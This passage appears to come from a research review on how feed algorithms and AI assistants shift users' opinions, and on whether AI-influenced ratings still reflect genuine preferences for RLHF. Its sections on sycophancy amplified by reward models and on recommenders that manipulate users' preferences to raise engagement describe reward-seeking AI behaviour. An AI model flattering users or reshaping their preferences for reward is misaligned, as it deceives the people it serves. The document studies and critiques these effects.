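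This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The new follows would clearly outlast the algorithm, but no participant had the algorithm switched on and later off, so the persistence of the new opinions is inferred from other people. Opinions may also last without a steady supply of posts to support them. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

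### The earlier null result on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best-known study of feed algorithms had tested only the effect of switching them off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. The study included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People on chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. But their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

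A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It also found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures.

Meta recruited participants for the feed experiment through invitations at the top of their own feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The participants were therefore existing users. Philine Widmer, a researcher on the X experiment, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that such users may already have had years of exposure.

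Suppose that earlier exposure has moved everyone by an amount E and that no further change is under way. People who keep the algorithm stay at E. Among those who switch it off, a share s of the change survives until the final survey. The experiment then measures

effect of switching off = s × E − E = −(1 − s) × E

This kind of experiment measures the part of the effect E that reverses during the study. If E is 5 points and nine tenths of it persists, the measured change is only half a point. If all of it persists, the measured change is zero, however large E is.

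On X, the confidence interval for the effect of switching the algorithm off rules out a reversal of much more than 0.03 SD. If the algorithm originally moved long-standing users by 0.12 SD, as it did new ones, less than a quarter of that change reversed in seven weeks.

Persistence could therefore explain why the two studies differ, but other explanations also fit. Facebook's ranking in 2020 may never have pushed opinions in one direction. The studies agree on affective polarization, which did not change on Facebook or on X, even when X users switched the algorithm on, so there is no difference to explain for that outcome. An experiment that introduced Facebook's ranking to people who had not used it before would help distinguish between these explanations.

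The formula applies equally to chatbots. Suppose researchers ask half of a group of regular users to give up their assistant for two months, and the two halves end up with the same opinions. The assistant may never have influenced them, or it may have influenced them years ago with lasting effect. A study that takes AI away can usefully show what would happen if people stopped using it, but not how they came to think as they do. To find that out, researchers could recruit people who don't yet use the system and randomly assign them to start now or later. Where such people are too rare, researchers can give existing users something new, as Stray and colleagues did with their rankings.

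### Replacing a personalised feed with random posts

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested what happens when a feed stops following its user's tastes. A TikTok-like platform in India, which Kalra calls TipTop, gave 2 million users posts drawn at random and left the personalised feeds of 6 million others unchanged. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version during the first month, in early 2023. It focuses on "toxic" posts, those that a classifier rated as abusive, including attacks on India's Muslim minority.

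Users with random feeds spent 35 percent less time on the platform. They saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts but shared only 20 percent fewer, so they shared a larger proportion of those they saw. Kalra reports that this proportion was 18 percent higher, but the totals imply about 10 percent (0.80 / 0.73 = 1.10), so the figure probably depends on how one averages over users.

Kalra concludes that people's own tastes largely determine what they share. In the accompanying model, the toxic proportion of a user's shares, *s*, depends on the toxic proportion of the feed, *q*, and on the user's taste for toxic posts, *p*:

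s = q^θ × p^(1 − θ)

θ would be 0 if the feed had no effect on what people shared, and 1 if they shared the same mixture they saw. Kalra's main estimate is 0.16, so halving the toxic proportion of someone's feed would reduce the toxic proportion of their shares by only about 10 percent (0.5^0.16 ≈ 0.90).

The model assumes that tastes are fixed, because *p* stays the same whatever the feed contains, so the experiment does not show that they are. The higher sharing rate could also have another cause, since someone who likes to forward one angry post a day will forward a larger proportion of them when fewer appear. Kalra suggests that people sought out the posts they were missing, and users with random feeds did search more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.01 percent of those viewed.

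A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes after the experiment. Kalra could rule out effects of 5 percentage points or more, which is good evidence against a large change. But the effects on opinion in the X experiment ranged from 4.7 to 7.4 points, so Kalra's survey could have missed an effect at the lower end of that range. Users who had previously seen the most toxic posts also reported spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found similar material.

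For most of these people, the experiment again tested the effect of switching personalisation off. They had all viewed at least 200 posts on the platform in a single month before it began. The experiment therefore could not show whether someone had always had a taste for hateful posts or had acquired it from months of personalised recommendations.

Users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts provide a weak test of starting exposure. They saw more of these posts in a random feed, about 13 a month instead of 10, but did not share more of them. This is some evidence that tastes are stable, although three extra posts a month may be too few to change anybody.

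### A campaign that retrained a recommender

The X, Meta and TipTop experiments measured how people responded to a change in their feeds. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, also followed what the recommender did next. They studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Comparing 100,000 users in the campaign with 100,000 others, they describe a loop:

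1. Before the campaign, the recommender rarely showed some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether they would like them.
2. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of the sleep reminders for a random 10 percent of users. The boost worked only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. About 18 percent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others.
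3. The campaign group stayed on the app longer. Their late-night use was 14.75 percent higher than that of the comparison group, and their total use was 2.18 percent higher.
4. The recommender updated its picture of these users from how they had responded.
5. After the boost ended, the two groups' feeds still differed. Over the next eight weeks, games took up a 3.9 percent larger share of the campaign group's recommendations and sports a 1.3 percent larger share, while the share of civic news was 0.9 percent smaller.
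6. The campaign group's total use remained about 1 percent higher for six weeks. Their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the differences in steps 2, 3, 5 and 6. Steps 1 and 4 are interpretation, because the researchers could not observe what the recommender had learned.

To support that interpretation, they separated exposure from choice:

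videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The campaign group's recommendations shifted most toward the categories that celebrity fans had tended to see before the campaign, as one would expect if the recommender had inferred an interest in celebrities. The share of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, but the size of the rise did not follow this pattern. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to better matching of videos to users, but acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that users became more attached to the platform in general. Live stream viewing, which the campaign did not target, stayed the same, which makes greater attachment a less likely explanation.

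Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. The share of recommendations going to celebrity entertainment itself rose only 0.6 percent after the campaign, far less than the share going to games. The ranking also depends on the time of day, so if the campaign group had got into the habit of staying up later, the recommender would have shown them more of what it usually shows at night, even if it had learned nothing new about them. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns, but a new late-night habit could change the average mix of videos.

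The study also reports that late-night use rose by 93 percent among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. This percentage is too high because the study divides the increase by the average late-night use of users in general. About a third of those users were never on the app at night that week, so they could not have received a boosted video.

Even so, this is an unusually complete record of change in both people and the recommender. A brief change in the feed altered what people did, and for weeks afterwards both their behaviour and their recommendations differed from the comparison group's. It is not a clear case of drift, because Luo and colleagues may be right that people's tastes stayed the same and the recommender learned what they were. In that case, the lasting adaptation was mostly on the AI's side.

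A frozen reference could show whether the people or the recommender sustained the change. After the campaign, the platform could have restored the recommender's earlier profiles for a random half of the campaign group. If that half's late-night use had then fallen back to the comparison group's level, the updated profiles must have been sustaining it. If it had stayed high, the people themselves must have changed, at least in their habits.

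### Where acculturation measures would help

Profile fit would add a direct test of whether people move toward their feed. The X researchers saved posts from 784 participants at the start but asked about policy and current events only at the end, so they could compare groups but not each person's earlier and later opinions. If they had asked the same questions at both dates, they could have coded the positions in the saved posts and measured whether each person's answers moved toward those positions.

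Like a personalised assistant, a personalised feed is a poor reference on its own, because the match between user and feed can improve without the user changing. Researchers could instead use the feed of a new account with no history, or the difference between one person's algorithmic and chronological feeds. That difference would isolate what the algorithm adds to the user's own choices. It would also suit the results from X, where people moved toward the added content rather than the average post.

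Identification questionnaires such as the Vancouver Index don't work well for recommendation feeds. The statement "I believe in the values of my feed" has no clear meaning when the feed contains opposing views and the user can't tell which posts the ranking promoted. Feeds also don't share one mainstream culture that everyone could join. On X, conservative posts made up 9 percent of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 54 percent in those of Republicans and independents.

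Acculturation also concerns whole groups, while these experiments change only individuals' feeds. If a ranking promotes angry posts, writers may produce more of them, and people who switch to a chronological feed will see those posts too. In the Chinese experiment, the comparison group used a recommender that also learned from the campaign group, which would make the measured effects too small.

Simulations can apply a change to everyone at once. In the model by Pisani and colleagues, giving all users a chronological feed spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets and made audiences less divided, effects that experiments on individuals are not designed to detect. But users in the model can only retweet accounts they retweeted the month before, so it leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which is how the algorithm on X seems to have had its most lasting effect.

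## Whether feedback shaped by AI still shows what people want

Recommender systems learn from clicks that their own rankings influenced, and chat assistants could have the same problem with ratings. If people's judgments move toward an assistant's defaults, their ratings will move too, and developers will train the next model on those ratings.

### What a rating has to be

When developers train a reward model on someone's choice between two answers, they assume the choice reflects a preference the person already had. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides this assumption into three: the person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many people's choices recovers the right signal where they disagree. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) points out that developers often collect only one choice per pair of answers, which also assumes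 that a different rater, wording or screen layout would have given much the same result.

If AI changes its users, their preferences must also be independent of the system they are rating. Otherwise, their ratings can be consistent and still be a poor guide to what they want.

Many rating tasks probably come close to meeting these conditions. If only one of two answers gives the correct total for a bill, most people will choose it, whatever chatbots they have used. Chatbot use is more likely to affect judgments about harm, tact or political balance.

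### People who know they are training an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people behave differently when an AI will learn from them. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Many people reject low offers, even though accepting would earn them more money.

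In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon as a reminder. They did not mention training to the other 103. The training group rejected more of the offers of $1 to $3, but the two groups treated higher offers about the same. Rejecting offers cost participants a very small amount of real money, because they received a bonus of 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

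People in the training group might have rejected low offers to get better ones for themselves later. A second experiment tested this by having 127 people train an AI they would meet again and 107 train one that only other people would meet, while a control group of 101 trained no AI. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between them.

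*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. People who had trained an AI earlier still rejected more low offers. Treiman and colleagues describe this as a habit, although people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

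The rejections may be a better guide than people's usual behaviour for a developer who wants to know how an AI *should* split money, but they would mislead one who wants to predict which offers people normally accept. The persistence is a further difficulty, because even people's usual behaviour had changed after the training session. Training the AI had a lasting effect on participants, but this was not drift toward AI norms, since they were trying to change the AI's behaviour rather than adopt it. The evidence comes from a single game with tiny stakes, and the webcam icon may have made the training groups feel watched.

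### Raters who did not notice a swapped choice

*Choice blindness* is psychologists' term for the failure to notice a swapped choice. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87 percent of the swaps.

Wu repeated this with the kind of task that AI raters do. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI answers, picked the better answer in each pair and explained why. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91 percent), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One person had picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

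The 91 percent is not an error rate for ratings, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary training, and a person can choose sensibly between two unfamiliar paragraphs and soon forget which one they chose. The page also showed only one answer, without the other for comparison. Some participants' explanations still matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered part of it. But people readily defended answers they had rejected, so a rater's explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1 percent of pairs, when guessing would give about 50 percent, which is a more direct sign that ratings are unreliable.

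Replacing human raters with language models creates other problems. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected, and nine almost never accepted this. But when Wu correctly named a model's choice and pressed it to change that choice, the typical model did so about 91 percent of the time. An AI judge's ratings also reflect its own AI norm, so they can't replace a measurement of what people want.

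### What random errors do to a reward model

In a separate test, Wu randomly flipped labels in a public dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on it. The signal, which is the average amount by which the preferred answer outscored the other, fell by half with about 16 percent of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, changed much less. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

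The Bradley–Terry model explains why the two measures differ. If raters prefer A to B with probability p, and a share f of the labels is flipped, then

P(label favours A) = (1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.9 and a fifth of the labels are wrong. The labels then favour A 74 percent of the time, and A's lead in score falls by more than half, from 2.2 to about 1.05. A is still ahead, so a check based only on which answer scores higher would miss the drop.

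Random errors therefore weaken the signal but don't reverse it. When half the labels are wrong, no signal remains, and picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking one at random, although the top score kept rising with the number of answers.

Errors do more damage when they are concentrated on close calls. When Wu flipped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the signal nearly disappeared, whereas flipping the 30 percent with the clearest winners left it largely intact. A preference picked up from an AI could also most easily decide the choice in close calls.

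### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse asked the same people the same political questions months apart and found that many of their answers were close to random. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from genuine preferences, errors caused by the task, and *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

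Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in PRISM, the collection of conversations behind the two-year follow-up. In 44 cases, someone had rated identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

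They selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common such ratings are. A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea because it contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts differed only in wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of pairs. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

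Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. (The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only 6.6 points.)

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. But some of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from the rating scale, because a person who rates every dangerous prompt 100 can't be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. Filtering for consistency would then favour strict raters, whether or not they judge better. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve the trained model.

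Consistency checks also miss differences in meaning. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean comforting. A user who learned what counts as helpful from using a chatbot for two years would pass the same checks.

### How training enlarges a shared bias

If many raters make the same error, the reward model learns it as a preference, and further training can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

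Suppose that an answer can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and that the model initially does each half the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 percent of comparisons, the reward model gives it a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(0.2 × β)

| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
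|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

A slight preference among raters can become nearly universal behaviour in the model. The example is simplified, because real answers of each kind vary in score. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The effect is small if the model was already almost certain to correct the mistake.

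To test how reward models affect sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common for those prompts and less common for the rest.

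This supports the claim that optimization amplifies a bias in the reward model, but the test began with trained reward models, so it can't show how much of the bias came from raters. Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Nobody has tested this yet, but it would apply to anyone who clicks the thumbs-up button in their own chat.

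Drift could enter the ratings in the same way. If years of AI use led 55 percent of raters to favour answers typical of AI, training could give the next model a much stronger bias toward those answers than the raters had. Its users might then drift further. No study has observed this whole loop in a real assistant.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing the scores of answers that agree with a user's mistake. On factual questions, developers can check whether the user is mistaken. A penalty on answers that resemble the AI norm would be harder to justify, because on questions of values, the AI's default may be what people would have wanted anyway.

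### Noise and consensus

Developers often check ratings by measuring how often raters agree. This can catch careless or erratic raters, but not a bias that raters share. If individual ratings vary by 20 points around the average, the typical chance error is 2 points with 100 raters and 0.2 points with 10,000. If every rater has shifted by 5 points in the same direction, the average is off by 5 points however many raters there are.

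In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about raters who work under stress. They offer it as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data yet. Averaging does not remove a shift that many raters share, whatever its cause, even if the raters never influence one another.

Unstable preferences therefore look different in the data from preferences that have drifted. In this invented example, 100 people choose between answer A, which is typical of AI, and answer B, and all of them choose again a week later.

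| | Prefer B | Chance that two raters agree | Give the same answer a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a stable preference | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| 30 people start answering at random | 57% | 51% | 85% |
| 30 supporters of B come to prefer A | 30% | 58% | 100% |

Asking raters the same question twice exposes the random answers, which have barely changed the result. The drift has reversed the majority, but raters now agree with one another more than before and each gives the same answer when asked again, so the drifted data look at least as good as the original on both standard checks.

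Removing inconsistent raters can increase the influence of drift. If 30 of 100 raters answer inconsistently and another 20 have drifted toward AI norms, removing the inconsistent raters raises the drifted share from 20 to 29 percent.

High agreement can also be genuine. To check, developers could keep a fixed set of answer pairs with the ratings people gave them years earlier. New raters would judge the same pairs, and the developers would compare the ratings of heavy AI users with those of people who rarely use AI. A difference between the groups could have other causes, but without this comparison nobody would have reason to suspect drift.

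### Asking people again later

Another possible remedy is to let people reconsider their ratings. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini soon after it happens. If an email on a similar subject appears later, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel, the extension shows them the conversation again and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

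Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, an average of 44 hours later. Trust ratings fell for 32 of those conversations and rose for 8. Trust was the only one of five reported measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and with five tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

The sample is smaller than the 71 ratings suggest. Ratings of clarity changed in 29 cases and fell every time. If those changes were independent, chance would almost never produce this result, yet the reported p-value is 0.068. That figure makes sense if the test compared averages for the few participants whose ratings changed. Analysing people rather than single ratings is reasonable, but eight people are too few to establish a general pattern.

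The study also had no comparison group that rated the conversations again without a related email. Asking people whether they would change a rating may prompt them to change it. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how often the AI simply affirmed her. The related emails also did not prove that participants had acted on the AI's advice.

Participants' accounts nevertheless show what a second rating can add. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. She lowered her rating because she had new information about the answer. Her preference had not changed, since she had wanted a correct answer all along.

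Delayed ratings could therefore correct hasty judgments, especially when later events show whether the advice was good. They are much less useful for detecting drift. Someone whose standards have moved toward the AI norm over two years will apply the new standards both now and a few days later. A delay helps only if the first rating was made before the person's standards changed, or if those standards return to what they were before the second rating.

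### Which uses of feedback drift would damage

How drift harms feedback depends on why developers collect that feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority.

Under *extension*, raters apply the developers' judgment to more cases than the developers could handle themselves. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences and favoured raters who agreed with them. Drift matters here only if it moves raters away from the developers. The developers can detect this by labelling some cases themselves, unless they have drifted too. That is quite possible, since they probably use AI more than most people do.

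Ratings are valuable as *evidence* about facts because the majority of a large group is less likely to be wrong than one person. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all repeat the answer of a chatbot that is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 percent of the time. Drift could seriously damage this evidence, but developers can detect it by checking the answers against the facts.

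Ratings can also be evidence about what the public thinks. They still accurately show what people want today if raters have drifted toward AI norms only as much as everyone else. Paid raters may have drifted further because they read AI answers all day, and a survey of the general public could show whether they have. The same ratings can badly mislead developers who want to know what people would have wanted without AI, and sampling more of today's users won't help.

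Under *authority*, raters resemble a small legislature. Their choices count because they represent the public, whether or not they match some correct answer, and changing their minds doesn't disqualify them. But Coyne argues that this authority requires independence from the developers, and drift could undermine that independence without anyone interfering in the vote. If users absorb the defaults that developers chose for a model, representative users may then vote for those defaults. The developers could truthfully report that the public had decided, even though part of the decision was originally their own.

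Coyne warns of a related problem, that developers appear to hand responsibility to raters while keeping control themselves. Coyne recommends separating the different things raters judge instead of using one process for all of them. In measuring drift, this would mean checking factual ratings against the facts. Current ratings would be compared with earlier ones, and with those of infrequent AI users, only on questions of value, where agreement among current users is least informative.

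## Which preferences an AI should serve if it can change them

A developer who finds that heavy AI users rate answers differently than they did years ago still has to decide which ratings to train on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Either choice goes against one of her requests. The problem is worse if the assistant caused her to change her mind. Training for user satisfaction might have taught it to soothe Alice's worries about her health instead of urging her to eat well, because soothing her earns better ratings, and she really would end up satisfied.

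### A reward function that the AI can change

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the person wants and never changes.

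Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge events. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can now change both the world and the person:

(state, θ, action) → (next state, next θ)

The same step can therefore get different scores depending on which θ is used to score it. The total is still a sum of rewards, but someone has to choose which θ to use for each reward.

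Sometimes no policy is best according to every θ that the AI could bring about. Carroll and colleagues call such cases *normatively ambiguous*. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob scores this at −100 per step now, but would score it at 100 as a believer. These scores alone don't determine which Bob is right, because the same scores could describe a case where the influence seems good. For example, someone who dreads learning to swim might score it at −100 now and at 100 after becoming a keen swimmer, and many people would favor the later preference.

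### Two periods of news or clickbait

In this invented example, the best recommendations depend on which preferences the recommender serves. A recommender shows a user either news or clickbait in each of two periods. At first, the user values news at 6 and clickbait at 4. One period of clickbait changes these values to 2 and 9, while news leaves them unchanged. Without the recommender, the user would value news at 5 and clickbait at 6 by the second period, because friends forward a lot of clickbait.

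| Plan | Current preferences in each period | Initial preferences | Altered preferences | Counterfactual preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News twice | 6 + 6 = **12** | 6 + 6 = **12** | 2 + 2 = **4** | 6 + 5 = **11** |
| Clickbait twice | 4 + 9 = **13** | 4 + 4 = **8** | 9 + 9 = **18** | 4 + 6 = **10** |
| News, then clickbait | 6 + 4 = **10** | 6 + 4 = **10** | 2 + 9 = **11** | 6 + 6 = **12** |
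| Clickbait, then news | 4 + 2 = **6** | 4 + 6 = **10** | 9 + 2 = **11** | 4 + 5 = **9** |

Clickbait twice narrowly beats news twice when judged by the user's preferences at each moment. News twice wins 12 to 8 under the user's initial preferences, but clickbait twice wins 18 to 4 under the altered preferences. News followed by clickbait scores highest under counterfactual preferences, the ones the user would have had without the AI.

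An AI that serves *final preferences* scores everything by the preferences the user ends up with. Two periods of news would leave this user unchanged, so that plan would score 12 instead of 4, but clickbait would still score highest at 18. This target gives an AI the most freedom to change people, because the original user's objections don't count once the change is complete.

Carroll and colleagues roughly match these targets to existing methods. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time serve current preferences, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF comes close to serving final preferences because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Developers who train a reward model and then train an AI against it for a long time may be serving initial preferences.

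### How far ahead the AI plans

The *planning horizon* is the number of periods over which an AI adds up rewards. A recommender with a horizon of one period shows this user news, because 6 is more than 4. With a horizon of two periods, it switches to clickbait. Over ten periods, clickbait earns 85 (4 + 9 × 9) and news earns 60 (10 × 6), because clickbait earns less than news only in the first period, while it changes the user, and earns more in every later period.

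Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible switch from one to the other. If the changed person can give a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever can, an AI that serves current preferences will change the person once its horizon is long enough. In Bob's case, the influence brings a net gain from the third step.

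Shortening the horizon can remove this incentive, but it can also create others. Suppose another user values clickbait at 7 and news at 6, but one period of clickbait damages their trust and lowers those values to 3 and 2. A recommender with a horizon of one period picks clickbait both times and scores 7 + 3 = 10. One that planned both periods together would show news first and clickbait second, scoring 6 + 7 = 13, because the loss of trust would come too late to affect its total. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A very short horizon would also make an AI worse at tasks such as teaching, where the benefit may come much later.

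### Problems with each target

An AI that serves people's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when developers learn his preferences, an AI serving those preferences will keep him a believer and pull him back if he begins to doubt. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's first answers might encourage the unhealthy thinking that brought the patient to therapy.

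Serving a person's initial preferences can even lead an AI to change that person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI serving this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and finds he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it.

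Counterfactual preferences avoid some of this lock-in, since people also change without AI. But an AI that serves these preferences has no reason to help people improve on what they would have become on their own. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter version that forbids the AI from altering the natural course of people's preferences at all, but in most of their examples it only allows the AI to do nothing.

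Developers could instead pick one set of preferences as the right one. A common candidate is *considered preferences*, which *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Someone still has to decide how much information is adequate. Serving such preferences can also change them, as it did with the poet.

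The most cautious proposal by Carroll and colleagues is ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). An AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person that it could bring about would find the policy at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved by some versions' standards without becoming worse by others'.

In the news example, the result depends on what "doing nothing" means.

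| What the user sees without the recommender | Score by initial / altered preferences | Plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| News twice | 12 / 4 | Only news twice |
| One of each | 10 / 11 | Only one of each, in either order |
| Nothing, worth 0 to everyone | 0 / 0 | All four |

When the platform would show something anyway, the rule allows the recommender to do only the equivalent. When the alternative is a blank screen, every plan passes and none is better than another by both standards, so the rule gives no guidance. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction because inaction always passes. The last row shows that the rule can also permit too much.

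### A simulated penalty for changing people

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested a compromise in a simulation. Each simulated user's preferences were a point on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users tended to pick items close to their preferences and gradually came to prefer what they expected the feed to offer. Users whose preferences were at 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users' preferences there.

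The researchers estimated and penalised these shifts in four steps:

1. They recorded 10,000 histories of ten steps each, showing what various recommenders offered and what users chose.
2. They trained a neural network to work out users' preferences from these records and predict their next choices. It never saw the true preferences, but the researchers did give it the formula by which preferences lead to choices.
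3. They fed the network's predictions back into it, step by step, to simulate how users would change under a recommender that nobody had deployed yet.
4. They scored the items that users chose by three standards: the users' current preferences, their initial ones, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

The size of a shift is then

induced shift = score by current preferences − score by reference preferences

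where the reference is either the initial or the random-feed preferences. To penalise shifts, the researchers trained recommenders to maximise the sum of all three scores, with equal weights. The table gives the results with access to the users' true preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
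| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender did best by the preferences it had produced and worst by the other two standards, as in the two-period example. The penalty reversed the order, but it also reduced the recommender's engagement by about 30 percent, which the paper describes as slight. The three scores add up to 16.05 with the penalty and 6.33 without it, but the researchers had trained the penalised version to maximise that sum. The higher total therefore shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that users were better off.

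A real company would not know its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained and scored recommenders with the neural network's estimates of them. The penalised version scored higher than the unpenalised one on both the estimated and the true scores, but the estimates were sometimes far off. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, the estimated score by random-feed preferences was 1.48, while the true score was −1.83. A company relying on the estimate would have thought that people who had never used its recommender would quite like its choices, when they would have disliked them.

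The simulation shows that a penalty can work if people behave roughly as the model assumes. It can't show how often real recommenders manipulate preferences, because the researchers designed it to reward manipulation.

### Why a random feed is not neutral

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have compared users with people who could see everything on offer and choose freely. As a practical substitute, they used a random feed, which at least removes the recommender's own strategy. But a random feed also influences people, so it doesn't show their natural state either. In the simulation, it moved users toward the part of the circle opposite the one the other recommenders favoured. When Kalra gave real users in India random posts, they spent about a third less time on the platform.

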